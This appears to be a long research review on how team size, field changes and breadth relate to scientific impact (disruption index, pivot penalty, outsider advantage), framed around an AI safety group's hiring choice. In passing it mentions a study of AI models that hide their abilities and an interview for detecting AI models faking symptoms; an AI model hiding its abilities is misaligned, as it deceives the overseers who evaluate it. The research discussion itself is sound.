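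Leibel and Bornmann describe a similar possibility for small teams, in which a researcher with a radical idea has few earlier works to cite. The paper that introduced the h-index, a popular measure of a scientist's output and citations, had only six references and started a new line of research. A short reference list may sometimes be a sign of originality, but it also automatically raises a paper's disruption score.

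These explanations can all be true at once, and none of the studies separates them. Controlling for references made little difference in Leibel and Bornmann's data. Half of their 60 preferred models included that control, and the estimates were small with or without it. But they had already excluded papers with fewer than ten references, where the arithmetic has its strongest effect.

### The one-reference index

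Deleting references is a crude remedy, so Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure. It compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. For a single reference, the score is

*d* = (*N* − 2*a*) / (*N* + *b*)

where *N* is the number of papers that cite the paper being scored, *a* is the number that cite both it and the reference, and *b* is the number that cite only the reference.

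Ana's paper scores (8 − 2) / (8 + 4) = 0.50 against the psychiatry article and (8 − 2) / (8 + 8) = 0.38 against the machine learning article, her original two references, for an average of 0.44. Adding her third reference, which scores (8 − 2) / (8 + 6) = 0.43, barely changes the average, whereas it cut the standard index by more than half.

On this measure, the average score rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. The rise appeared in four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

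Huang and Xie then tested whether the new index could pick out papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs. Each number below is the chance that a randomly chosen recognised paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Recognised papers | Number tested | Standard index | One-reference index | Reference count alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
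| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Nobel Prizes | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

On two of the lists, the standard index usually ranks the recognised paper below the ordinary one. The last row matters most for machine learning because it covers Test of Time awards, which honour older papers that proved influential, mostly from computer science conferences. The standard index is barely better than chance at finding these papers. Given these results, the safety group should not use it to judge candidates.

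### Disruption or citation count

The new index does much better, but it may be identifying highly cited papers instead of disruptive ones. Suppose a prize-winning paper has 10,000 citations and one of its references has 500. Even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the prize-winning paper, the score is (10,000 − 1,000) / 10,000, or 0.9, which is close to the maximum although nobody has stopped citing the reference. An ordinary paper with 10 citations and the same reference can score at most 10 / 510, or 0.02, even if none of the 10 papers citing it also cite the reference.

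A paper with many more citations than most of its references will therefore score high almost automatically. Prize-winning papers are usually among the most cited in their fields, so citation count alone would probably also separate them very well from ordinary papers. Huang and Xie tested reference count as a rival explanation and ruled it out, but they did not report the same test for citation count, the more plausible rival. Until somebody runs that test, their benchmark results are weak evidence that the index measures disruption.

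The same problem affects their main result. Papers by larger teams are known to receive more citations on average, and the one-reference index rises with citations, so the increase from 0.19 to 0.25 may be partly due to those extra citations.

In their 2026 reply, Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the Bose-Einstein paper. That paper scores −0.55 on the standard index in their data but 0.61 on the new one. It scores −0.59 against its most-cited reference, an earlier report of the same effect in rubidium, because later authors cite the two together. It scores close to 1 against some little-known papers it cites on experimental methods. The new index weights all references equally, so the minor ones outweigh the one that mattered most.

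Of the 511 Nobel papers in the reply, 107 had negative scores on the standard index, which marks them as developing earlier work. On the new one-reference index, 106 of those scores became positive. When the researchers ignored the sign of the scores, the standard index's result for identifying prize papers rose from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for the one-reference index. Prize papers tend to have strongly positive or strongly negative scores, so a measure can be good at finding important papers but poor at telling disruption from development.

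Nobel papers also don't show whether small or large teams do better. Wu and colleagues found that disruptive papers by small teams were nearly three times as common among Nobel papers as among comparable papers. Huang and Xie found that Nobel papers averaged 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for similar papers. Both findings can be true if a few Nobel papers had hundreds of authors, which would raise the average.

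### What the dispute leaves standing

Papers by larger teams score lower on the standard disruption index in the raw data, and even the critics reproduce this. Large teams probably write more papers that others cite together with earlier work. The evidence that small teams are much more likely to produce breakthroughs is far weaker. Once researchers add controls, the difference in scores is a small fraction of a standard deviation, and a reasonable change of method can reverse it.

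Solo papers are also more likely to go uncited, a kind of failure that these scores leave out. In Huang and Xie's data, 39% of solo papers had never been cited, compared with 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors. Their analysis excluded uncited papers, as did the main results of the 2019 study.

These findings don't show whether the safety group should hire a broad or a narrow researcher, because the number of authors does not measure breadth. Ana and Ben each count as a team of one when they write alone, although one is narrow and the other broad. Uzzi and colleagues found that larger teams' papers more often have tail novelty, but researchers would need a record of what each member worked on before to test whether mixed backgrounds help.

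A high disruption score does not indicate breadth either. In a study of what the index measures, Lin and colleagues examined 49,077 highly cited and highly disruptive papers and found that about half shared a field with their most-cited reference. Many of these papers therefore displaced earlier work by giving a better answer to a question in their own field, which a specialist may be well placed to do.

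## The loss of impact when researchers change field

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared 25.8 million papers and 1.72 million US patents with their creators' earlier work. They found that the further researchers moved from their recent work, the less likely their new work was to become highly cited, which they call the pivot penalty. This is the most direct evidence so far for hiring the machine learning specialist, but it concerns individual papers and patents, while an employer cares about years of work.

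### Measuring a change of direction

Pivot size measures how far a new paper's cited journals differ from those of the author's earlier work. Hill and colleagues counted how often the new paper cited each journal and how often the author's papers from the previous three years had done so. They then compared the two sets of counts:

pivot size = 1 − cos(new references, earlier references)

A pivot size of 0 means the author cited the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 means the old and new references have no journal in common. For patents, the researchers compared technology classes instead of journals. They averaged the authors' pivot sizes when a work had several authors.

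Suppose there are only two journals, one in machine learning and one in psychiatry, and all of Ana's recent references are to the machine learning journal. She writes a paper that cites it 30 times and the psychiatry journal 40 times. The cosine similarity is 30 / √(30² + 40²), or 0.6, so the pivot size is 0.4. If she had cited only the psychiatry journal, the pivot size would be 1. Her paper on AI models that hide their abilities, with 37 machine learning references and three from psychiatry, has a pivot size of just 0.003. That paper has tail novelty but is hardly a pivot, so a specialist can borrow from a distant field without making the kind of move that Hill and colleagues studied.

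Real reference lists cover many more journals, so pivot sizes are usually larger. Three researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020 show the range. One had already studied a related coronavirus in camels and scored 0.18. Another moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine and scored 0.51. The third had mostly modelled crime and scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic.

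Pivot size does not measure how broad a researcher's work is. If Ben's recent references were split evenly between the two journals, a paper citing only the machine learning journal would score 0.29, even though he already works in that field.

A database that merged two people with the same name would also produce large pivots. Hill and colleagues manually checked ten authors with pivots above 0.95, and all ten papers did belong to those authors.

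### Hits, failures and market value

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Papers with the smallest pivots also received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest received about 55% fewer.

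Papers with large pivots were less likely to be highly cited, and the gap was widest for the most cited papers. Papers in the lowest tenth by pivot size were about three times as likely as those in the highest tenth to reach the top 10% by citations, and about seven times as likely to reach the top 0.1%. The ratio for the top 1% lies in between. These results count against the idea that a large pivot is a good gamble because it occasionally leads to something extraordinary. They seem to conflict with studies in which outsiders produced unusually important results.

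Slow recognition doesn't explain the penalty either. Papers with several distant first-time combinations took about four years to overtake others in citations, but Hill and colleagues found a similar pivot penalty over two, five and ten years.

The study also covers some of the failures that citation studies usually miss. Researchers posted 1.07 million preprints, papers made public before formal publication, between 2015 and 2018 on the sites it examined. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots were later formally published, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest. If the same share of all high-pivot work goes unpublished, its hit rate falls from 2.2% to about 1.5%. This is a reduction of about a third, although the study's supplement gives it as two-thirds. Projects that never reached a preprint are still missing from the data.

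Citations reflect the attention of other researchers, so Hill and colleagues also looked at how investors valued patents. They used estimates of value for 802,000 patents owned by listed companies, based on how the company's share price moved on the day the patent came out. Patents with larger pivots were worth substantially less.

The penalty appeared in 93.5% of 153 scientific fields and 91.3% of 127 patent classes, and in most of them it grew over time. The ten scientific fields without it contained only 0.18% of papers, but the three largest of those fields were in computing. Citation databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a computer scientist who always cites the same conference can seem to keep changing direction. The larger branches of computer science did show the penalty, but pivot size is probably still a less reliable measure in machine learning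 than in medicine.

### Talent, effort and reputation

Weaker researchers may pivot more often, perhaps because their earlier work went badly. To account for this, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. The hit rate was 2.1 percentage points above the person's own average for papers with the smallest pivots and 1.8 points below it for papers with the largest. This gap of 3.9 points is about three quarters of the raw gap of 5.2 points. Lasting differences between people account for the other quarter.

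Talent and other stable traits account for more of the penalty in two narrower samples. Hill and colleagues estimated how far the chance of a hit falls as pivot size goes from 0 to 1. For papers published in 2010, comparing researchers with themselves reduced the estimated fall from 7.8 percentage points to 5.3. For a sample of papers from 2005 to 2010 by authors who had published repeatedly in the same journal, it reduced the fall from 7.5 points to 4.1. Between half and three quarters of the raw penalty remains after accounting for these traits.

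The comparison can't account for differences in effort or responsibility. Every co-authored paper counts as part of a researcher's record, so a statistician who spends a week helping surgeons with their data may appear to have made a large pivot. If the surgeons' paper has less impact than her own papers, that is weak evidence of what she could achieve in surgical research if she committed to it.

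Impact may also fall because readers overlook good papers by people they have never heard of. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person in the same journal, which reach roughly the same readers. In the 2005–2010 sample, the estimated fall shrank from 4.1 points to 3.1, so reputation and audience may explain about a quarter of the within-person penalty. The test is imperfect because a large journal has several audiences. It may also understate the penalty, since the journal's editors have already rejected the least successful pivots.

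A similar penalty exists before people have much reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who wanted to change discipline were less likely to get into a PhD programme. A letter from a recommender who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. This suggests that admissions committees doubted the applicants' preparation or fit, and trusted the judgement of someone in the field.

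### Novelty without convention

Hill and colleagues looked for an explanation by using the scores based on atypical journal pairs to examine what knowledge researchers combine when they pivot. Between 49% and 58% of papers with large pivots had tail novelty, compared with 31% of papers with the smallest pivots. But only 27% to 30% of papers with large pivots were highly conventional, compared with 79% of those with the smallest. Researchers who moved a long way made unusual combinations more often, but built on familiar ones much less often. Papers that mix the two do best on average, and papers with large pivots usually lacked the strong conventional base.

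This explanation accounts for only part of the penalty. Applying the gains from high conventionality and tail novelty in Uzzi and colleagues' data to the shares above gives about 6.1 hits per 100 papers for the smallest pivots and 4.7 to 5.1 for the largest. That is a gap of 1.0 to 1.4 points, compared with an actual gap of 5.2, because the extra novelty of the largest pivots makes up for much of their lower conventionality. The calculation is rough because Uzzi and colleagues' figures come from 1990s papers in a different database.

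The study's own regressions support this. Among papers from 2010 with middling conventionality, the chance of a hit fell by 10.1 percentage points as pivot size rose from 0 to 1, and by 9.8 points after controlling for the exact novelty and conventionality scores. Field-changers' papers typically have low conventionality, but most of the penalty must come from something else. Newcomers may not know which questions matter, which methods have already failed or which results the field doubts, and a reference list would reveal little of that.

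### What happens after a retraction

Researchers usually choose when to change direction, and their reasons may also affect how well their next paper does. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed researchers to move. They used 13,455 papers that journals had retracted. The retractions gave researchers who had relied on one of these papers, but had not written it, a sudden reason to work on something else.

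The comparison group consisted of researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year and had published at a similar rate. Hill and colleagues compared how pivot size and hit rate changed in the two groups after the retraction, and took the difference as the effect. They ran a smaller version of the analysis in psychology, based on a project that tried to repeat 100 studies published in 2008 and failed to reproduce 64 of them. Those failures cast doubt on the work of people who had cited the 64 studies repeatedly.

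The last row of the table shows how far the hit rate should fall if the extra pivoting were the only cause. It is calculated from the within-person estimates above, a fall of 4.1 to 5.3 points as pivot size goes from 0 to 1.

| | Cited a retracted paper | Cited it at least twice | Repeatedly cited a failed psychology study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers affected | 164,988 | 18,505 | 843 |
| Rise in pivot size | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
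| Fall in hit rate, in percentage points | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Fall expected from pivoting alone | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The researchers who had relied most on a retracted paper moved furthest from their earlier work and lost the most impact, as we would expect if the retraction was the cause. But the falls in impact are three to four times as large as ordinary pivots would produce.

One possible reason is that forced moves turn out worse than chosen ones. People who choose to change field often have a promising idea or a collaborator waiting, whereas someone who moves because of a retraction may have neither. If so, the ordinary estimates understate how much impact researchers lose when they are forced to change field. Those estimates would still be the better guide for the safety group, since its candidates have chosen to apply.

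The other possibility is that a retraction lowers impact for reasons unrelated to pivoting. It may discredit a whole topic, so that fewer people work on it and cite later papers about it, including papers by researchers who stayed. Researchers may also have to spend a year rechecking old results, or lose a grant. Hill and colleagues estimated the effect of pivoting by attributing the whole fall in impact to the rise in pivot size, which is valid only if none of this happens. In psychology, their method implies that raising pivot size from 0 to 1 would lower the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. That estimate is so imprecise that its margin of error includes a penalty of ordinary size, but doubts about a line of research could easily have hurt everyone working on it.

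Hill and colleagues point out a bias in the opposite direction. A retraction may also reduce citations to papers that the affected researchers had already published, which would make the later decline look smaller. When Hill and colleagues counted only citations from the first two years after publication, to limit this bias, the falls grew to 0.7 and 1.1 points. The retraction study is good evidence that losing the basis of their work reduces researchers' later impact, but much weaker evidence about how much of that loss comes from changing direction.

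### The rush to study COVID-19

In 2020, researchers published about 95,500 papers on COVID-19, many by people who had never worked on a coronavirus. An AI safety group that recruits from other fields is asking people to make a similar change of field.

The papers were too recent to have collected many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by the share of its journal's earlier papers that had become hits. Larger pivots again went with worse results, including among papers that the same person published that year. But the relationship was negative in only 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% for other papers from 2020. Some of the exceptions may be due to chance, because the researchers included fields with as few as 20 papers.

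Researchers seem to have tried to make up for their lack of experience by working with others. COVID-19 papers had 1.5 more authors than was typical in their fields, and their authors were unusually likely to be working together for the first time. Larger teams and teams with new members produced papers in better journals, but the penalty appeared in every kind of team. It also appeared among young and older scientists, and among those with and without grants.

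These comparisons use the average pivot size of a paper's authors, so a new coauthor who already knows the subject can lower it. Ana's own pivot size was 0.4 for her paper with 30 machine learning references and 40 from psychiatry. A psychiatrist who had cited only psychiatry would have a pivot size of 0.2 and would bring the team's average down to 0.3.

### One paper or a career

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, arranged one review of the working paper. Kao and Reinstein (2025) describe the review in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. The reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the finding but raised concerns about the use of journals instead of fields, the timing of rewards, changing journal preferences, and the benefits of pivoting, which the study had hardly explored.

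The published study partly answers the first three concerns. The penalty remained when Hill and colleagues sorted references into 154 fields instead of 40,225 journals, when they changed the citation window, and when they compared papers by the same person in the same journal. The fourth concern remains because the study does not show whether people who change field bring lasting benefits to the new field, or whether they do better once they have settled in. Hill and colleagues leave long-run changes of field to future work.

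Their measure is poorly suited to that question because it looks back only three years. Suppose someone writes one paper a year with 40 references, and her references switch completely from one journal to another. The first paper after the switch has a pivot size of 1. The second scores 0.55, because one of the last three papers is now in the new area, and the third scores 0.11. From the fourth paper onwards the score is 0, and she looks like a specialist who never moved. The safety group would want to know whether her work has caught up by then.

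Hill and colleagues estimate that when researchers first enter one of 22 broad fields, their pivot size typically rises from about 0.5 to 0.7, which corresponds to a hit rate about 40% lower. If the loss affected only the first two or three papers, an employer planning to keep someone for ten years could reasonably accept it.

Some career studies suggest that the loss is temporary. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026) reviews several of them. Among physicists, those who changed direction most between their early and late work gained most in citations. Biomedical researchers did better when they concentrated on a few topics within each three-year period, and also when they changed topics from one period to the next. The most cited computer scientists covered varied subjects over a career but worked on only one or two at a time. In another study, though, people who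 switched often between consecutive papers received fewer citations. Together, these results suggest that people who move occasionally and then stay for a while do better. The results may overstate how well such people do, because anyone who changed field and then left research would drop out of the comparison.

The PhD study is less encouraging. Students who changed discipline were less likely than others to graduate, and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact. If admissions committees held them to a higher standard, those who got in should have been stronger than average, which would make their results even more discouraging.

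Alnor's own analysis helps to explain when changing field reduces impact. He distinguishes experience, the amount of work someone has done on a topic, from specialisation, the share of their work that concerns it. A junior researcher whose five papers are all about heart transplants is more specialised than a professor with 25 papers on transplants and 25 on other subjects, but the professor is more experienced. Alnor measured both for the teams behind almost a million biomedical papers. Teams one standard deviation above the average in specialisation were 55% more likely to produce a top-5% paper than teams one standard deviation below it. For experience, the same comparison gave a difference of 133%.

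The advantage held when Alnor compared papers that the same team published in the same year. The odds of a hit were 109% higher when the team had a lot of experience with the paper's topic, and 50% higher when it was highly specialised in it. Part of this may be because better-known researchers attract citations regardless of what they know. But the results suggest that newcomers do badly because they have done too little work in the new field, rather than because they have worked elsewhere. This fits Nee and colleagues' finding that depth mattered more than breadth. The group should consider how much serious machine learning work Ben has done, and ignore what fraction of his output it is.

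Machine learning researchers have sometimes lost impact by staying with the same topics. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading conferences before deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, came to dominate the field. They scored the similarity between each person's new and earlier papers from 0 to 100. From 2013 onwards, a score ten points higher was associated with citations about two percentile points lower than the same person would otherwise have received, but also with about 0.3 more papers a year at those conferences.

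This conflicts with the pivot penalty less than it seems to, because most of these researchers were adopting new methods inside a field they already knew, which is a smaller step than coming from psychiatry or tax law. The effect is also modest. But it shows that experience can lose value when a field changes quickly, so the group should check whether people still use the methods a specialist knows.

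Hill and colleagues' main results also only cover papers up to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release. Zheng and colleagues found that a growing share of papers published after 2022 started a new line of work for their authors. It is too early to tell whether these moves led to a smaller loss of impact than earlier ones.

### Hiring experts or rewarding explorers

Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that the journal *Nature*, which published the study, responded with an editorial arguing that institutions should encourage and celebrate researchers willing to explore new fields. That may be right for science as a whole, which could gain from moves that are bad for the people who make them. But an employer with money for only one post has to bear much of the loss of impact itself.

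Hill and colleagues advise organisations that want to enter a new area to consider hiring people who are already expert in it, instead of expecting existing staff to change direction. They also recommend keeping a diverse range of researchers, so that someone is already close to the next important problem when it appears. If the job will be mostly machine learning, the advice to hire existing experts favours the specialist, or Ben if he has enough recent work in the field. If the group already has several machine learning experts and its next project depends on understanding how people fake symptoms, the same advice favours a psychiatrist.

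## Surprising results from outsiders, broad individuals and mixed teams

The pivot penalty suggests that researchers do worse when they move away from what they know. But Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, found that the biomedical papers published furthest from their authors' usual journals were 3.5 times as likely as an average paper to become highly cited. These outsiders had a clearer advantage than broad individuals or mixed teams. The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they measured different kinds of move. The outsider advantage also rests on weaker comparisons than the pivot penalty does.

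### Surprise as a failed prediction

Shi and Evans built a statistical model that learns which things researchers usually combine in papers up to a given year, then predicts the next year's combinations. A paper counts as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability.

They scored each paper twice, once using its keywords, which show what the paper is about, and once using the journals in its reference list, which show what fields the authors drew on. For biomedical papers, the keywords are terms for diseases, chemicals and methods that curators at the US National Library of Medicine attach to each article.

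The model works out a set of research areas from the data and gives every keyword or journal a share in each area. It expects a combination to be common if its members belong to the same area and are already popular:

λ = Σ_d Π_i *θ*_id × Π_i *r*_i

Here λ is the expected number of papers with the combination, *θ*_id is the share of item *i* in area *d*, and *r*_i is the item's popularity. The surprise score uses only the first part, so a keyword isn't surprising merely because few people use it:

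surprise = −log Σ_d Π_i *θ*_id

Suppose there are two areas, machine learning and psychiatry. Each machine learning journal has a share of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and each psychiatry journal has the reverse. For two machine learning journals, the sum is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, which gives a surprise of 0.20. For one journal of each kind, the sum is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, which gives a surprise of 1.71.

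Uzzi and colleagues scored journals in pairs, whereas this model scores the whole list at once. Any two of three keywords can share an area even if no area includes all three. A paper that uses all three is then surprising, although every pair is familiar.

To test the model, Shi and Evans gave it a real combination from the following year and a random one of the same size. In biomedicine, the model scored the real combination higher 98% of the time for keywords and 99% for journals. The results were 97% and 88% in physics, and 95% and 83% for patents, where technology classes replaced keywords and journals. The test is easier than it sounds, because most random combinations make no sense. It shows that the model captures which topics belong together, but not that it can forecast particular papers.

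The formula also tends to give longer lists higher surprise scores. Each extra item multiplies the terms in the sum by a share of at most 1, so the score can only stay the same or rise. In the example above, the list of 20 machine learning journals has a surprise of 2.11, which is higher than the mixed pair's. The article's methods describe no correction for length. Longer lists often go with more citations, so length may explain part of the link between surprise and citations.

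### Surprising papers among the most cited

Shi and Evans measured surprise in about 10 million biomedical papers, 149,000 physics papers and 2.4 million patents, all from 2000 or earlier. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 10% by citations for its year, a looser threshold than the usual 5%.

The biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as average to be hits, and those with the most surprising journals were four times as likely. The two surprise scores were almost unrelated, and nearly half of the papers that ranked highest on both were hits.

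The paper that introduced Fura-2, a fluorescent chemical that binds to calcium, was in the 99th percentile for both keywords and journals, and has more than 16,000 citations. A 1997 paper on a program for searching protein and DNA databases was in the 97th percentile for journals but only the 15th for keywords. It drew on distant fields to produce a tool for a familiar task, and became one of the 15 most cited articles of all time.

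Shi and Evans write that improbability can predict up to half of outsized impact. This refers to the hit rate among the most surprising papers, which could still supply only a small share of all hits. Shi and Evans divided papers into 30 equal groups by each of two scores, making 900 combinations. If the scores are unrelated, the highest combination contains about 0.1% of papers. Even if half of those papers were hits, they would make up only about 0.6% of all hits.

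Prize committees seem to value a different kind of surprise, since Nobel-winning papers had very surprising keywords but less surprising journals than the average paper. Shi and Evans suspect that award-giving communities undervalue work from outside their own fields. Alternatively, papers spanning several fields may collect more citations because they have more potential readers, whether or not they contain a greater discovery. Either explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that novel papers gained citations mainly from other fields.

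### Breadth in a career, a team or a move

Shi and Evans then asked where the breadth behind hit papers came from. They compared three measures based on the journals where the papers' authors had published before.

| Where the breadth lies | How Shi and Evans measured it | Relationship with hits in biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| In individuals | Surprise of all the journals in which one researcher had published, averaged over the authors | Gradual rise |
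| Across the team | Surprise of all the journals in which any of the authors had published | Gradual rise |
| Between authors and audience | Average distance from those journals to the one that published the paper | Steeper rise, to 3.5 times the average |

They call the last kind of breadth a knowledge expedition. If Ana has published only in machine learning journals, the distance in the example with two areas is 0.82 for a paper in a psychiatry journal and 0.18 for another paper in machine learning. Papers with a large distance were more likely to be hits, even when their authors had narrow careers and similar backgrounds. The advantage was even larger in physics, but in patents distance had no significant relationship with hits.

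*Adapting to LLMs* (2025) cites the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view that scientific revolutions tend to come from outside the dominant groups, and adds that outsiders are freer from a discipline's conventions. It also notes that outsiders can struggle to get recognition.

In an earlier version of the study, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, Shi and Evans (2019) went further, claiming that most breakthroughs occur when researchers from a distant field solve a problem. The hit rates don't support that. If the most distant papers are the top one of 30 equal groups, they make up 3.3% of papers and, at 3.5 times the average hit rate, about 12% of hits.

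Some insiders also count as outsiders under the distance measure. If Ben's three fields are all about as far apart as machine learning and psychiatry, he would score about 0.61 for publishing in a machine learning journal, even though he already works in that field. Ana and a psychiatrist would together score 0.50 for a paper in a psychiatry journal.

General journals such as *Nature* could distort the result more seriously, because the model presumably spreads them over many areas. If *Nature* had equal shares in ten areas, its distance from any journal would be 0.9, and anyone who published there would seem to have made a long expedition. In their main analysis, Shi and Evans did not compare papers within the same journal, so the figure of 3.5 may partly measure the advantage of appearing in a famous journal.

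Like the surprise score, the measures of individual and team breadth are flawed because they rise with the number of journals. A specialist who had published in 20 machine learning journals would count as broader than someone who had published in one machine learning journal and one psychiatry journal. So the gradual rise for broad individuals is poor evidence for or against hiring Ben.

### The outsider advantage and the pivot penalty

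Hill and colleagues judged a move by a paper's references, not by the journal that published it. This is one of several differences that could explain why movers did badly in their study while outsiders did well in the other.

For the results on surprising keywords and journals, it is reasonable to say that Shi and Evans examined only papers that turned out to be surprising, while Hill and colleagues examined everything that movers published. This difference can't explain the outsider advantage, because there Shi and Evans sorted papers by the distance between authors and journal, whatever those papers combined. Controlling for unusual combinations also barely reduced the pivot penalty.

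Unpublished failures could make outsiders look better than they are. Shi and Evans studied only published papers, and they suspect that surprising work does well partly because reviewers treat it so sceptically. Outsiders have to convince reviewers in a distant field, so more of their attempts may fail. But the most distant papers had a hit rate of about 35%, compared with 10% overall, so many attempts would have to fail to remove the whole advantage. If every ordinary project led to a paper, the hit rates per project would be equal only if fewer than three in ten outsider projects did. If outsider projects were published at the same rate as preprints with the largest pivots, which is two-thirds, their hit rate would be about 23%, still more than twice the average. Projects that never reached a preprint could lower it further.

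A more promising explanation is that successful outsiders bring a mature method to a problem that the new field already knows. Suppose a psychiatrist adapts a well-tested interview for detecting faked symptoms, tries it on AI models and publishes the results in a machine learning journal. Her audience is new, but her pivot size is small if she cites mostly psychiatry. If Ana builds a paper on psychiatric research that is new to her and publishes it in her usual machine learning journal, her pivot size is large but her audience is the same. The first paper would count as an expedition and the second as a pivot.

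The database program fits this explanation, and so do expert recommendations on Faculty Opinions (formerly F1000Prime). The experts were especially likely to label papers that cited surprising journals as technical advances, interesting hypotheses or controversial. But this evidence concerns the journals that papers cited, not the distance between authors and audience. Shi and Evans describe outsiders as solving the new audience's problems, although their data don't show who first posed a problem or how mature the method was. They also found that scientists cite journals close to the one they are publishing in far more than distant ones. An outsider who cites journals close to the new audience's will have a larger pivot, so the two measures probably overlap for many papers. Testing the explanation would require calculating both measures for the same papers.

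The studies also used different comparison groups. Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was highly cited for its field and year, while Shi and Evans compared it with all biomedical papers from that year. If cancer papers usually receive more citations than statistics papers, a statistician who publishes in a cancer journal may reach the top 10% of biomedicine with a paper that isn't highly cited for cancer research. Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person in the same journal, which guards against the problem with *Nature*. Shi and Evans's results stop in 2000, and the pivot penalty has grown over time in most fields.

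The pivot penalty is the better guide to what happens when people move away from what they know, because it held up in these stricter comparisons. The outsider result is a reason to look for people who can apply what they already know to one of the safety group's problems. It favours the psychiatrist with a tested interview more than it favours Ben, unless one of his other fields offers something equally useful.

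### Generalists in teams of inventors

Researchers can't easily test whether a team should get its breadth from one member or from several. In *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, Boudreau and Kaushik (2024) note that causal evidence on how knowledge diversity affects teams is limited. Members may combine each other's ideas or divide the work among specialists, and their relationships can help or hinder both.

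In their 2012 working paper *The Renaissance of the Renaissance Man?*, Melero and Palomeras used patents to compare the two sources of breadth. They studied 39,894 teams of inventors at 1,987 firms in the US electrical and electronics industry between 1985 and 1999. For each team, they counted the technology classes in which at least one member had already patented and calculated the average number of classes per member.

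Suppose two teams of three inventors both cover three classes. In the first, each inventor has worked in a different class. In the second, one inventor has worked in all three and the others in one each. Both teams have the same variety, but the average breadth of their members is 1 in the first and 1.67 in the second.

Melero and Palomeras compared teams within the same firm and controlled for factors such as team size and the number and quality of members' earlier patents. Each extra patent class in the average member's record was associated with 2.36% more citations to the new patent, or 3.66% more when they counted broader technology categories instead. Once they accounted for individual breadth, the variety of the whole team had no significant effect, so breadth seemed to help only when individual members had it.

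The advantage is small. In a team of three, replacing an inventor who has worked in one class with one who has worked in five raises average breadth by 1.33, which corresponds to about 3% more citations, all else equal. Individual breadth and team variety were highly correlated (0.87 for classes), which makes their effects hard to separate. The study did not compare patents by the same inventor with each other, so generalists may have differed from specialists in ways that their earlier patents don't show.

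Melero and Palomeras argue that a generalist can combine knowledge from different fields without relying on others, translate between specialists and notice when a colleague isn't doing their share. They found that generalists' teams drew on a wider range of earlier patents, but this accounted for only about a tenth of the teams' advantage. They attribute the rest to better communication and motivation, which they didn't measure directly.

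They also dispute the burden of knowledge theory's assumption that innovators need to reach the frontier, since a new combination of two older technologies can still be an advance. But they accept that a generalist needs a minimum depth in each area. The published version, *The Renaissance Man is not dead!* (Melero and Palomeras, 2015), makes the narrower claim that generalists are especially valuable when the context is uncertain. It also warns that a lack of specialised contributions can be a disadvantage.

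This is some support for Ben, particularly if the group doesn't yet know which methods will work. But the inventors were developing products for firms in one industry, so their results may not carry over to AI safety research. *Organizing for innovation* suggests that differences between technologies may explain why studies of team composition contradict each other.

*Jack of all trades and master of knowledge* is closer to academic science. It uses researchers' unexpected adoption of Microsoft Kinect, a motion-sensing device, to compare people of similar ability who had no experience with motion sensing. The more diversified researchers were more successful at exploring the new knowledge.

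### Comic-book creators

*Superman or the Fantastic Four?* (Taylor and Greve, 2006) compared individuals and teams in the comic-book industry. It looked at the genres creators had worked in, such as crime or fantasy, and at how much the resulting comics were worth.

According to Big Think's *Lateral thinking*, the number of genres mattered more than any other factor. A team of three people with one genre each did better than an individual who had worked in two. But individuals who had worked in more than four genres did better than teams with the same combined experience, so individuals were better at combining diverse knowledge if they had enough of it.

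Taylor and Greve also found that comics by teams varied more in value than comics by individuals. An organisation that needs one great success and can tolerate several failures might prefer more variable results, even if the average is no higher.

Taylor says in *Different Roads to Innovation* (Kardashian, 2011) that teams perform poorly while their members learn to communicate, then improve until they perform almost as well as a brilliant individual. He warns that teams fail if their members are merely good at their own specialities. A safety group that hires a psychiatrist for one short project might therefore see few of the benefits.

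The study is about comics, which are very different from science. Michigan Public (2019), reviewing a book that cites the study, objected that commercial value doesn't measure a comic's quality. A high price shows that buyers want something, but a scientific result also has to be true. Genres are also probably quicker to learn than sciences. A writer can move from crime to fantasy without years of retraining, but few researchers could do serious work in five fields. Ben has worked in three, and it isn't clear whether a field of research corresponds to one genre or several.

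### Visiting and staff scientists at large facilities

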